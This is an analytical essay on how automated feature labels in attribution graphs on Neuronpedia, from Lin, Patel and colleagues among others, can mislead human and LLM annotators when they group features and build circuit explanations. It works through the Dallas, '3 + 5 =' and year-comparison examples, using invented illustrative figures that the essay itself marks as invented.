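Labelling methods mostly use the token where a feature is most active and the text close to it. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this "locality bias" and test how much it leaves out, using individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than transcoder features.

They chose 128 neurons at random from each layer. For each neuron, they found the 20 passages that activated it most among 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens. They then used gradients to estimate how much each token in a passage contributed to the neuron's activation. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, an increasing share of the activation came from tokens further back.

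The same holds for effects on the output. Arora and colleagues took 100 documents and, for each next token, found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to it. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half of the time. A feature on "Dallas" can likewise affect the answer several tokens later, through attention and other features. The list of promoted outputs on a feature's page doesn't include these indirect effects.

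Neuronpedia's June 2025 method uses 24-token excerpts, which are longer than eight tokens but still short, and separate token lists that probably draw attention to local patterns. This fits the weakness Lin described, but Arora and colleagues' experiment doesn't confirm it, because they measured where a neuron's activation comes from, not whether its label is right. For example, a neuron may depend on fifty earlier words to detect that a text is about finance, but a labelling model may still identify the topic from the last ten.

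### Six kinds of error

The cases above fall into six kinds of error, and a test that matches labels to texts would detect only some of them. The last column is a judgement based on how the tests work, not a measured result.

| Error | Example | Would matching labels to texts expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong role: detecting instead of promoting, or the reverse | "citation numbers" for the feature that Lin's method labels "say 8" | Probably not, if the texts do contain citations |
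| Wrong sense | "belt" for a feature that Puri and colleagues trace to the phrase "under someone's belt" | No, because the texts contain the word |
| Too broad | "references to problematic situations or conflicts that cause trouble" for a feature that responds most to "into trouble" | Only if the other texts are closely related |
| Too narrow | A label that fits the strongest activations but not the weaker ones | Only if the test includes weaker activations |
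| One facet of several | A list of names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna" for a neuron that also responds to "is" and to some code | Only if the test includes the other facets |
| Wrong sign | "southern capitals" for a group of neurons that makes those capitals less likely | No, because the texts are the same either way |

A single score can be very misleading. The neuron in the fifth row has a label that scored 0.77 on a test in which a model predicts activations from the label, but Puri and colleagues found that its purity was close to zero.

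The last row is hypothetical, since Arora and colleagues' method detected the negative effect and marked it in the label, "not[southern capitals]". When they switched off the group with this label, the probability of "Austin" rose from 96.5% to 98.4%. Neuronpedia's method would have more trouble here, because it gives the labelling model the outputs a feature promotes but not those it suppresses. FADE would not reliably catch the error either. Its faithfulness score counts only increases in the concept, which Puri and colleagues list as a limitation.

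## How do the labels shape the groups and explanations that people build?

A wrong label affects an explanation only if an annotator acts on it. They can do so when deciding which nodes to open, dismiss as noise, or group together, what to call each group, and which path through the groups to present as the explanation. Other evidence exists for each of these decisions, but on Neuronpedia most of it takes more effort to reach than the label, which appears as soon as the annotator hovers over a node.

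| Decision | How a label can influence it | Other evidence | Extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a node | Makes the node look relevant or irrelevant to the prompt | Its layer and token position; its links to the output | None for layer and position; some clicking to follow the links |
| Dismiss a node | A vague or off-topic label gives a reason to skip it | Activating texts and promoted outputs | A click and some reading, for a node that already looks unpromising |
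| Group nodes | Similar wording makes features look alike | Shared edges; a comparison of the features' texts | Opening every candidate and comparing them |
| Name the group | Supplies a ready-made name | The prompt, and the evidence for all the members | Reading that evidence again with the group in mind |
| Choose the path | Makes some sequences of names look more sensible than others | Edge weights; steering experiments | None for the weights; separate work for the experiments |

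For a single node the extra effort is small, but a graph can have hundreds of nodes.

### Opening and dismissing nodes

Patel and colleagues point out that people who trace circuits often work backward from the output, looking first at the nodes that contribute most to the answer, then at the nodes that contribute to those. The program computes the edges without using any text, so they should provide a check on the labels. But an edge means little until the annotator knows what the node at the other end represents, and the quickest way to find out is to read its label. If the neighbouring labels are wrong too, the edges can make a wrong label look right.

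Dismissing a relevant node is a more serious mistake than opening an irrelevant one, which wastes perhaps half a minute. An annotator has no reason to return to a dismissed node, and the saved graph doesn't record why the annotator left it out.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines a graph for the small model GPT-2 on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. One feature in the graph ranked sixth of 146 in its contribution to the output "20". It activates most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, for instance on the "and" in "pros and cons". A label written from those texts would probably mention opposites, which seem to have nothing to do with the dates of a war, so the feature would be easy to dismiss.

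The researchers worked out the feature's role by running about 100 versions of the prompt, one for each starting year. When the starting year is odd, the feature promotes even numbers and suppresses odd ones. They concluded that it represents opposition in general, including the contrast between odd and even. They needed both the activating texts, which showed its connection to "pros and cons", and the numbers from these runs, which showed its effect on the years.

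### Grouping and naming in the Dallas graph

In their paper on the circuit-tracer library, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues link to their own annotated Dallas graph on Neuronpedia. The link lists every node they pinned and every group they made, so readers can reconstruct some of their decisions. They pinned 22 feature nodes and sorted 19 of them into five groups.

| Group | Nodes | Token where they are active | Layers |
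|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| state | 2 | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" | 18, 19 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

The nodes in each group all sit on the same token of the prompt. An annotator can see a node's position without opening it, so position alone would largely separate the "capital" nodes from the "state" nodes, however vague their labels were. But an annotator could not tell from position that the nodes on "Dallas" represent Texas. Position helps least at the last token, "is", which has nine of the 22 nodes and is the part of the graph closest to the answer. The annotators had to decide what each feature there does in order to sort six of the nodes into two groups and leave three ungrouped.

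One feature in layer 20 appears as two nodes. The annotators put the node active on "Dallas" in the "Texas" group but left the one active on "is" ungrouped. An automated label belongs to a feature, so both nodes would start with the same label, which could not have prompted this distinction. In another of their graphs, where Gemma-2-2B completes a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, they instead put both appearances of one feature in the "basketball" group.

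Similar wording also doesn't reliably show which features belong together. Neuronpedia's June 2025 labelling method covered layers 16 to 25, so three of the six "Texas" nodes would have had labels from the new method and the other three probably from the old one. An annotator comparing them would have seen terse labels beside wordy ones, even for features with the same role.

The graph also appears to include feature 5943 in layer 21, which was labelled "cities" in Lin's announcement of that method. The paper mentions a CLT with about 96,000 features per layer, but the graph almost certainly uses the transcoders that Lin labelled, because every feature number in the link is below 16,384, the size of those transcoders. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues put the feature in the group "capital cities / say a capital city". They labelled the features by hand, so they probably didn't start from "cities".

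Someone who did start from "cities" might have grouped the feature with Dallas, putting a feature that helps produce the answer among those that process the question. The annotator might notice this mistake from the feature's position. It is active on "is", which is not a city, and this suggests that it concerns the city that comes next. This evidence isn't conclusive, because attention can carry information about Dallas to the last token, but the annotator could also check the feature's edge to "Austin".

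Hand-written names can have the same weaknesses as automated labels. The name "preposition followed by place name" seems to describe the texts that usually activate the two features. In this prompt, though, they are active on "is", which isn't a preposition, before the place name appears. "Say a place name" might better describe their role here. In the Spanish graph, the largest group, with 13 of the 29 feature nodes, is named "Spanish / non-English text", which leaves open whether the features are specific to Spanish.

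A name can also make a group look more precise than it is. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe how models find a rhyme for "bent". Besides features for words ending in "-ent", the models appear to use features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". Grouping them all under the natural label "say a rhyme for bent" would hide that some fit the rhyme only loosely. They leave open whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one feature into several.

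### Choosing the path

The labels also affect which path the annotator chooses to present. The path "Dallas, Texas, capital, Austin" is convincing partly because a person would solve the problem that way. The graph also has edges for a direct route from Dallas to Austin, but that route has no intermediate step, so an annotator looking for a chain of reasoning could easily leave it out.

In Goodfire's graph, one feature ranks 14th of 137 by influence but works against the task, promoting small numbers and suppressing large ones. The explanation of how the model compares years would be neater without it. Goodfire reported it as an example of unexpected behaviour, but an annotator who picks nodes whose labels fit the expected explanation would probably leave it out.

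### What people have done on hosted graphs

According to Lin, users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the tool's release. *The circuits research landscape*, the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues, reports a total of over 7,000 by early August. The pace therefore fell from more than 300 graphs a day to about 40.

Neither count measures how many graphs people annotated. At one to two hours each, annotating 7,000 graphs would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours, so users probably took no more than a quick look at most of them. The hover labels have the most influence in a quick look, because the user may see little else.

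Experts made the graphs in the public menus, which come from Anthropic and the circuit-tracer collection. That collection includes the 15 reference graphs that Patel and colleagues used. Other users can ask to have their graphs added, and researchers can also upload graphs for other models. Lin's early examples were a graph of GPT-2 Small from Goodfire and a graph of Gelu-4L, a small model, from the research group EleutherAI.

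New users can learn the method from *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, a two-part YouTube series from August 2025 in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire show how to generate and analyse graphs. The joint review, released at the same time, reports that several groups reproduced many of the original findings, and that their graphs were generally sensible but had some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. It also raises the question of whether grouping could become more systematic or even automatic.

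Many of the shared examples repeat a known result, such as the Dallas case. An annotator who already expects to find Texas can recognise the right features even if the labels are poor, and may keep looking until finding them. These replications are therefore weak evidence about how well labels guide someone who doesn't know what to expect in a graph.

Two community projects from April 2026, both listed by Lin and colleagues, could reduce the dependence on labels. NP-Feature-Compare displays two features side by side, which makes it easier to check whether they belong in the same group. Circuit-Motifs uses a technique from systems biology to look for recurring patterns of connections in a graph. This kind of analysis can run on the edges alone, but someone still has to work out what the connected features represent.

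### How researchers label features in published studies

The most detailed published accounts describe researchers labelling features by hand. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues did so for both of their case studies, and they call feature annotation and grouping "highly manual processes". Their software doesn't display automated labels when it runs locally, but Neuronpedia adds them, so two people can annotate the same graph in the same interface when only one of them sees automated labels.

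Goodfire's researchers also worked from the evidence, and their replication doesn't mention automated labels. They took the 16 features that contributed most to each of the top ten outputs, which gave 160 before they removed duplicates. They then selected some with clear or interesting interpretations and sorted them by apparent function, but skipped the usual step of merging similar features into supernodes.

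For many features, the activating texts disagreed with the results from the 100 prompts. The top-ranked feature for the output "18" had texts suggesting that it responds to the later years in a series of dates, but in the experiment it strongly promoted ending years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11, although its activating texts contained a range of numbers. Goodfire's researchers could not explain the disagreement, but they suggest that their calculation may have missed interactions between features, so the texts are not necessarily misleading. An annotator who sees only a label based on the texts would not know about the disagreement.

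In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found features for "accountant" that were already active and helped to produce "an". At first they identified such features by reading activating texts and promoted tokens, and they grouped similar ones in a subset of the graphs. They then replaced this manual search with a rule.

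Their rule then counted a feature as a planning feature if it met two conditions:

1. It is active on the last token of the prompt.
2. It promotes the planned word or the start of it, or the word appears in 5 of the feature's 10 top activating texts.

The rule found features similar to those from the manual search. Hanna and Ameisen also tested the features by changing their activations. Setting them to zero made models that had answered correctly do worse on the "an" prompts, and multiplying them by five made models that had failed do much better. Multiplying the activations of random features didn't help.

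This rule uses much the same evidence as an automated label, but nobody has to put that evidence into words first, and another researcher can apply the rule and get the same features. However, it works only when the researcher knows which word to look for, so it would not have found Goodfire's odd-and-even feature.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also uses explicit criteria, in a semi-automated pipeline for detecting planning in Gemma-2-2B. It found that Gemma improvises on a poetry task where Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead. Someone who expected the published account of Claude to apply to Gemma could easily have read planning into a few suitably labelled features.

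Experts still do the interpretation in some recent work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to models that process images as well as text, and human experts derive the final circuit from each graph.

Unlike most users of a hosted graph, these researchers know the method well, have time to read the evidence and often run experiments afterwards. Their studies show that careful annotation is possible without starting labels, but they don't show what happens when someone with twenty minutes and no training relies on those labels.

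### The case for starting labels

The main argument for labels is that annotators don't have time to study every node. Suppose, using invented figures, that it takes 2 seconds to read a label and 30 seconds to open a node and study its evidence. Reading every label in the Dallas graph, which has 1,182 features, would take about 40 minutes. In a two-hour session, that would leave time to open about 160 nodes. Without labels, the annotator could open 240, but would have to choose them by influence and position.

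It isn't obvious which is better. A label can draw attention to a relevant feature far down the influence ranking, such as one with a specific and surprising subject. But the 15 reference graphs contain only about 34 grouped features on average, so an annotator could open all the features in a typical finished diagram in less than 20 minutes at the same rate. Reading labels first and then checking every node in the diagram would keep most of the speed of using labels and most of the protection of opening features, but it would miss nodes that the annotator dismissed because of a bad label.

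Labels may also help people find features that aren't in the graph. In August 2025, Lin found one by searching for a California feature, and adding it to the Dallas prompt changed the answer to Sacramento. He doesn't explain how the search works, but it presumably relies on labels. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues found California features without a search, by generating and annotating a second graph for a prompt about Oakland. This took more work but showed that the features were active in a comparable prompt.

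Annotators can edit a label, but they do so only when they have a reason to doubt it. They would be suspicious of "code snippets" on an important node in the Dallas graph, but not of a slightly wrong label such as "cities". Still, a rough first guess may be more useful than a blank node to someone who doesn't know where to begin.

### Has anyone tested the effect on annotators?

There seems to be no controlled study of people annotating attribution graphs with and without automated labels. Patel and colleagues compare finished human groups with machine-made ones, which doesn't show how a starting label changes what a person does. The joint review suggests a more useful measure, the time from observing a new behaviour to finding the correct explanation. Lindsey and colleagues propose using this to compare interpretability tools, and it could just as well be used to compare the same tool with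 and without labels.

The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' study, where one researcher read the labels first and wrongly rejected some of them. The study had only three people and no random assignment, so the difference between this researcher and the other two could easily come from the individuals rather than the order in which they read.

This researcher made these errors by taking roughly right labels too literally, which is surprising because one would expect a person who sees a label first to accept it too readily. A starting label can therefore mislead people by narrowing what they look for, even when they are checking it.

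Experiments on machine suggestions in other annotation tasks would be only a partial guide to how labels affect the way people group and explain nodes. Someone checking a suggested category for a sentence can usually see the sentence, and there is often an agreed answer to measure mistakes against. On a hosted graph, annotators have to click to see the evidence, they can skip most nodes, and experts may reasonably disagree about the right groups.

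## How can one wrong label distort a whole circuit account?

The damage a wrong label does depends on how the annotator treats the node with that label. A small example makes the options easier to compare. Its prompt and wrong label are real, but the graph and all its numbers are invented.

The prompt is "3 + 5 =", and the model answers "8". One feature promotes "8", but its starting label is "citation numbers", the label that an older method gave to the feature Lin relabelled "say 8". Two other features have correct labels, "numbers" and "addition". The output "8" directly receives 10 units of influence:

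- 4 from the mislabelled feature
- 3 from "numbers"
- 2 from "addition"
- 1 from everything else, which counts as reconstruction error

The mislabelled feature gets half of its input from the "numbers" feature and half from the "addition" feature, and those two get all of theirs from the prompt tokens. The correct account therefore has a middle step, in which "numbers" and "addition" together activate a "say 8" feature. That feature contributes more to the answer than any other.

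### Four ways to treat the node

An annotator who trusts the label may remove the node because citations seem irrelevant to a sum. The graph then lacks the middle step, so "numbers" and "addition" seem to produce "8" directly. "Numbers" also looks like the main cause because it supplies 3 of the remaining 5 units.

Another annotator might notice that this node has the strongest link to the output, keep it, and put it in a group called "citations". The diagram then has arrows from "numbers" and "addition" to "citations", and from "citations" to "8". To explain these arrows, the annotator could write that the model treats the sum like a reference it has seen before and recalls the answer instead of calculating it. This surprising finding would be false, even though every arrow in the diagram is correct.

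The annotator could also merge "citation numbers" with "numbers" because the labels share a word. This puts a feature that produces the answer into a group meant for features that read the question, and it hides the link between the two features. The arrow from "addition" gets thinner, because the program averages over the group's members and one of them receives nothing from "addition". The account then suggests that the digits largely determine the answer and that the plus sign hardly matters.

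Finally, the annotator could open the node, see that the example texts all continue with "8", and correct the label.

| Treatment of the node | Resulting account | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | "Numbers" and "addition" promote "8" directly | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Name it "citations" | The model recalls "8" from something like a reference | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Merge it with "numbers" | The digits largely determine the answer | 0.96 | 0.90 |
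| Correct it to "say 8" | "Numbers" and "addition" activate "say 8", which promotes "8" | 0.96 | 0.90 |

For replacement, 9 of the output's 10 units trace back to the prompt with the feature, and 5 without it. For completeness, the weights are 1 for the output, 0.4 for the mislabelled feature, 0.5 for "numbers" (0.3 directly and 0.2 through the mislabelled feature) and, by the same reasoning, 0.4 for "addition". This gives

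$$\frac{0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4}{1 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4} = 0.96, \qquad \frac{0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2}{1 + 0.3 + 0.2} = 0.67$$

with the feature and without it.

Both scores fall if the annotator drops the feature, but they are the same whether the feature is labeled correctly or mislabeled as "citations". An annotator who used the scores to choose between dropping the feature and labeling it "citations" would choose the false label, even though dropping the feature leaves an account that is incomplete but has no invented step.

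### Is this feature in the real graph?

Neuronpedia hosts a graph for this prompt. Patel and colleagues list "3 + 5 =", with the answer "8", among the 15 human-annotated graphs they used for comparison. Their list gives only prompts and answers, so it doesn't show whether the graph contains the feature that Lin relabelled. Even if it does, the feature's effect there could differ from its effect in the constructed example, since the outputs it most directly promotes are unrelated to 8.

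Other number features also have conflicting labels. For feature 8087 in layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia lists "numbers and calculations" from the older method and "data and numbers" from the June 2025 method, both written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. A user later changed only the labelling model, running the June 2025 method with GPT-5 mini, and got 'say "numbers"', with the explanation that the tokens after the peak are numeric. An annotator might group the feature with those that process the question after seeing either of the first two labels, but with those that produce the answer after seeing the third.

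### Why the scores ignore names

The program calculates the edges before anyone names anything, and the pruning code that Ameisen and colleagues published never uses a label.

Completeness and replacement scores depend only on the matrix of edges and the set of nodes that the annotator keeps, so shuffling the names of the groups doesn't change them. The Dallas graph that Birardi and Paulo scored has five named groups, and the names can be assigned to them in 5! = 120 ways. All 120 get the same scores, although 119 of them put at least two names on the wrong groups.

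Labels can still affect the scores indirectly, by influencing which nodes the annotator keeps. The scores fell when the annotator dropped "citation numbers" for this reason. But a low score doesn't show that a label is bad, because leaving out an uninteresting but necessary feature lowers the scores too.

Ameisen and colleagues say that the coherence of supernodes should also be evaluated, but they don't try to measure it and leave readers to check that the groupings are sensible. A reader can do this only by opening the features in each group, which is the work the annotator may have skipped.

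### When does a group absorb the error?

Some wrong labels do no harm because the annotator has other labels to compare them with. If four features in a group are labeled "Texas" and one is labeled "legal documents", most people will still call the group "Texas".

A simple calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose that each label is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The figure is illustrative and is not a measured error rate. In a graph with 21 labels, the expected number of wrong ones is 21 × 0.2 = 4.2, and the probability of at least one is

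$$1 - 0.8^{21} \approx 0.99$$

An annotator should therefore expect wrong labels in almost every finished graph. Now suppose that the annotator names each group after the majority of its labels. For a group of five, the name is right if at least three labels are right, which has probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2 + 0.8^5 \approx 0.94$$

If each group's name has about a 0.94 probability of being right, and errors are independent, the probability that all five names in a five-group graph are right is about 0.74. If each group had only one feature, with a 0.8 probability of a correct label, that probability would be about 0.33.

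Real groups vary in size. In Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example, the group "say D_" has six features and "say _A" has one, so a single bad label could change the name of the second group but probably not the first. In Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' Dallas graph, the groups have 5, 2, 6, 2 and 4 nodes. At the same invented accuracy of 0.8, the probability that every group has a majority of correct labels is only about 0.28, mainly because one wrong label in either two-node group leaves no majority. If the annotator resolves half of the ties correctly, the probability rises to about 0.51.

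Even these figures depend on the favourable assumptions that all the correct labels in a group suggest the same name, and that the mislabelled feature is already in the right group, where the correct labels outnumber its own. An annotator who sorts by label would never have put a feature labelled "citation numbers" in a group of "say 8" features, so the other labels could not correct the error. A wrong label affects a group least when the annotator has chosen the group's members by position, edges or example texts.

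The calculation also gives every label equal weight. In the constructed example, the wrong label is on the feature with the largest direct effect on the answer, so one wrong label out of three is enough to ruin the account.

### When the errors come together

The probabilities above assume that label errors are independent, which is false if a labelling method misreads a whole class of features. Lin says that older methods "usually fail at noticing" the "say X" features. The label "citation numbers" is one example, and the older label on Neuronpedia's 'say "one"' feature is probably another. Two examples don't show how common the problem is, but the older methods focus on the token where a feature is most active, which is a reason to expect the same mistake across the class.

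Suppose a graph has five groups of five features, and 20 of the 25 labels are right. The average accuracy is still 0.8, but all five errors are now in the group of "say X" features. Most of the labels in that group are wrong, so the chance of getting all five group names right falls from 0.74 to zero. The misnamed group is also likely to be the one closest to the output, where readers look to find out how the model chose its answer.

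If the labels in a group are always right or wrong together, the group's name is no more reliable than a single feature's label, however many features the group contains. Each group's name is then right with probability 0.8, and the names of all five groups are right with probability 0.33.

Shared errors are also harder to notice. One citation label among four "say 8" labels looks odd, but five labels about citations, references and page numbers seem to confirm each other, so the annotator could reasonably conclude that the model has a citation mechanism.

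The June 2025 method should reduce this problem in the later layers it covered, but the three labels for feature 8087 show that the role assigned to a feature can still depend on which model labels it. "Say X" features can also occur in earlier layers. In Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' Dallas graph, the group "capital cities / say a capital city" includes a layer 7 feature.

### What each kind of error does to the account

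Different labeling errors tend to distort the account in different ways. The examples in this table are all invented variations on "3 + 5 =".

| Error in the label | Likely effect on the account | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong role | Order reversed | "Say 8" becomes "the number 8", so the model seems to have the answer before it adds |
| Wrong sense | Step invented | "Addition" becomes "extensions to buildings", so the model seems to think about construction |
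| Too broad | Step missing | "Say 8" becomes "say a number", so nothing explains why the answer is 8 and not 7 |
| Too narrow | Step missing | "Addition" becomes "adding ingredients in recipes", and the annotator drops the node |
| One facet of several | Step missing or invented | "Numbers" becomes "dates" because dates dominate the strongest examples |
| Wrong sign | Suppression read as promotion, or the reverse | A feature that makes "8" less likely gets the label "say 8" |

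Annotators often trace a path backward from the output, so missing one feature in a chain of similar ones makes everything before it harder to trace. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking." The risk is greater with ordinary transcoders, which the first hosted Gemma-2-2B graphs used, than with a CLT. On one prompt about capitals, they measured an average path length of 3.7 with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven links made up entirely of Copenhagen features. An annotator will probably notice a wrong label in such a path if they read all the labels, but may lose the path there if they skip nodes whose labels seem irrelevant.

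Ameisen and colleagues also give a real example of a label that confuses one step with another. When they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they found "lookup table" features for particular pairs of digits. One responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Before they plotted its activity over all the sums, they had judged from its example texts and what came next that it represented any sum ending in 5.

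With that label, the account would skip the lookup and go directly from the two numbers to their sum. The transcoder can't do this in one step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly just adds a contribution from each. Let $g$ be the contribution of the first number and $h$ that of the second. Then

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

Suppose the feature is active whenever the sum is 5. It is then active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left are positive (taking the threshold as zero). At least one bracket on the right must also be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6. It is therefore not a feature for "the sum is 5", and the model needs something like the lookup features in between.

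Someone who knew this could reject the wrong account without inspecting any nodes. Accounts of other tasks can rarely be tested so strictly. Ameisen and colleagues admit to "numerous mistakes" in labelling the addition features from example texts alone, and they expect the problem to be much worse for features such as the many gradations of refusal.

Sign errors are easy to miss because the usual calculation of influence takes the absolute value of every edge. Suppose the mislabelled feature in "3 + 5 =" subtracts 4 units from "8" instead of adding them. The output's net input falls from 10 units to 2, but the feature still has 40% of the direct influence, and the completeness and replacement scores don't change. An annotator can still check the sign on the original edge, but one who relies on the influence ranking and a label like "say 8" will describe a feature that suppresses the answer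 as one that helps produce it.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, studied a circuit in which the sign matters in this way. The task is to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The circuit, which other researchers published in 2023 for GPT-2 small, consists of attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) instead of transcoder features. Its "Positive Name Movers" find a name in the sentence and make the model more likely to say it, while its "Negative Name Movers" make the model less likely to say the name they find. In one of the model's mistakes, a Positive Name Mover retrieved "Katie" less than it otherwise would have, and a Negative Name Mover retrieved "Katie" more. Both changes pushed the model toward "Vanessa". If both kinds of head had been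 labeled just "name mover", the Negative Name Mover's stronger retrieval of "Katie" would have looked like support for "Katie".

### Has a wrong label led to a published correction?

None of the works discussed so far reports that anyone corrected a published circuit account because of a wrong label. The closest case is the addition study, but Ameisen and colleagues describe its labelling mistakes in the same paper as the corrected account.

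Zhang and colleagues found a serious gap in a published account, but it came from missing components rather than a wrong label. When they replaced the rest of the model's activity with averages, the 2023 circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. They then added 63 combinations of attention head and sentence position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, this raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on the correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

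A wrong label can lead an annotator to leave out a component, and an account that lacks important parts can still fit every case where the model succeeds. For example, an annotator who drops the "say 8" feature can still point to "numbers" and "addition" as sensible causes of the right answer. An attribution graph for a single correct prompt contains no failures to check this explanation against.

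The claim that wrong labels distort circuit accounts therefore rests mainly on how the method works, with some support from mistakes that researchers caught in time. The lack of a documented correction is only weak evidence that the harm is rare, because few people seem to check other people's annotations. The most detailed published accounts use hand-labelled features, so errors from automated labels may be more common in the thousands of hosted graphs that never led to a paper.

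## What happens when a language model groups features by their labels?

Few people have time to annotate a graph properly, so an obvious shortcut is to have a language model group the features as well as label them. Patel and colleagues tried the simplest version of this by giving GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, a list of feature descriptions and asking it to sort them into named supernodes. At that stage, the model has only a description of each feature. An annotator who doubts a description can open the node and read the example texts, but the model can't, so it has no way to detect that a description is wrong.

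### Three passes over a list

The pipeline doesn't reuse Neuronpedia's stored labels. It takes five example texts per feature from Neuronpedia, and GPT-5 mini writes a new description from them, with a label of one to five words followed by a fragment or two of detail. The same model then does the grouping in three passes:

1. It receives the 50 features with the most influence on the output, proposes groups, names them, and leaves out features that seem irrelevant.
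2. It receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each one to an existing group, to no group or, rarely, to a new group.
3. It receives the result and cleans it up by merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones, moving misplaced features and renaming unclear groups.

In every pass it also receives the prompt and Gemma-2-2B's three most likely next tokens.

Annotating a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features with a language model costs about 5 cents, and a denser graph of about 585 features costs about 60 cents. If all 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia in August 2025 were that dense, annotating them this way would cost about $4,200, while doing it by hand would take thousands of hours.

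### What the instructions settle in advance

Patel and colleagues publish their prompts in full, and the prompts determine much of how the finished graphs look. The stated goal is a "cohesive attribution graph that highlights the main intent and meaning of the prompt". Each group should feel connected to at least one other and not like "an isolated curiosity". This makes sense for a readable diagram, but the computation it represents may not be cohesive. Goodfire's odd-and-even feature, whose example texts are about contrasts like "pros and cons", would look like an isolated curiosity in a graph about the dates of a war.

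Under the strictest rule, GPT-5 mini may not create groups for grammatical or structural patterns "under any circumstances" in the first pass. In the third pass, it dissolves any such groups that were created anyway. The general instructions make an exception for prompts about sentence structure, but the first-pass rule doesn't include it.

This matters because four of the 15 reference graphs that Patel and colleagues use for comparison are about grammar. One has the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which the model has to continue with "are" and not "is". The first illustration in the circuit-tracer paper by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues shows their annotated graph of this prompt next to a feature that seems to fire at the end of plural subjects. A machine annotator that strictly followed the first-pass rule would discard the groups that explain the answer. It is unclear whether GPT-5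 mini did so, because the eight graphs that Patel and colleagues show beside the human versions are about basketball, summer, currencies and languages, not grammar.

Another rule covers words with several senses. The instructions state that the prompt "commits to one active sense of every word in it". A human reader does settle on one sense, but the graph is supposed to help find out whether the model does. GPT-5 mini has to merge features for the other senses into a fallback group with a name like "capital (general)", and the instructions advise against names like "economic X". If the Dallas feature described as "capital (economics)" ends up in such a group, a reader of the diagram has no reason to ask why a feature for loans and investment is active in a question about Texas.

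The instructions also require groups to keep roles separate. "Say Austin" features and "Austin" features must never share a group, and a group's name may include "say" only if its members' descriptions do. If the descriptions are correct, this prevents the confusion of roles that spoiled the constructed "3 + 5 =" example. But it also makes errors in the descriptions permanent, because a feature described as "citation numbers" can't join a "say 8" group however much it promotes "8". GPT-5 mini must use "say" strictly when it writes the descriptions and prefer the plain concept when the evidence is unclear, so it will probably miss some "say X" features but wrongly label few others as "say X".

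Other rules help keep the groups accurate. Group names must come from the members' descriptions, not from the prompt or the answer. Features that suppress a concept must stay separate from those that represent it. Groups for competing answers, such as neighbouring states in a question about a capital, should usually remain after the clean-up.

### The comparison with human groups

Patel and colleagues scored human and machine groups the same way. For each group, a language model describes every member feature, and a second call condenses these descriptions into one description of the group. A judge model then uses the group's description in two tests. In *feature detection*, it must pick which of ten feature descriptions belongs to the group. In *text detection*, it must pick which five of ten texts activate the group's features. The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same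 graph.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
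| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the language model's groups are as interpretable as the human ones or slightly more so. The top-50 and top-100 settings give the fairest comparison because their groups are closest in size to the human ones.

The feature detection test favours the pipeline, which makes the top-50 setting's 14-point lead less impressive. The pipeline formed its groups from similar descriptions, and the test checks whether a description resembles a summary of other descriptions. Human annotators also group features by their role on the prompt, so a group like Ameisen and colleagues' "Michael Jordan", which includes a "synergy" feature, would score lower on this test. Text detection favours the pipeline less because it uses real texts, and there the two sets of groups score almost the same, at 81.8%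 and 81.7%.

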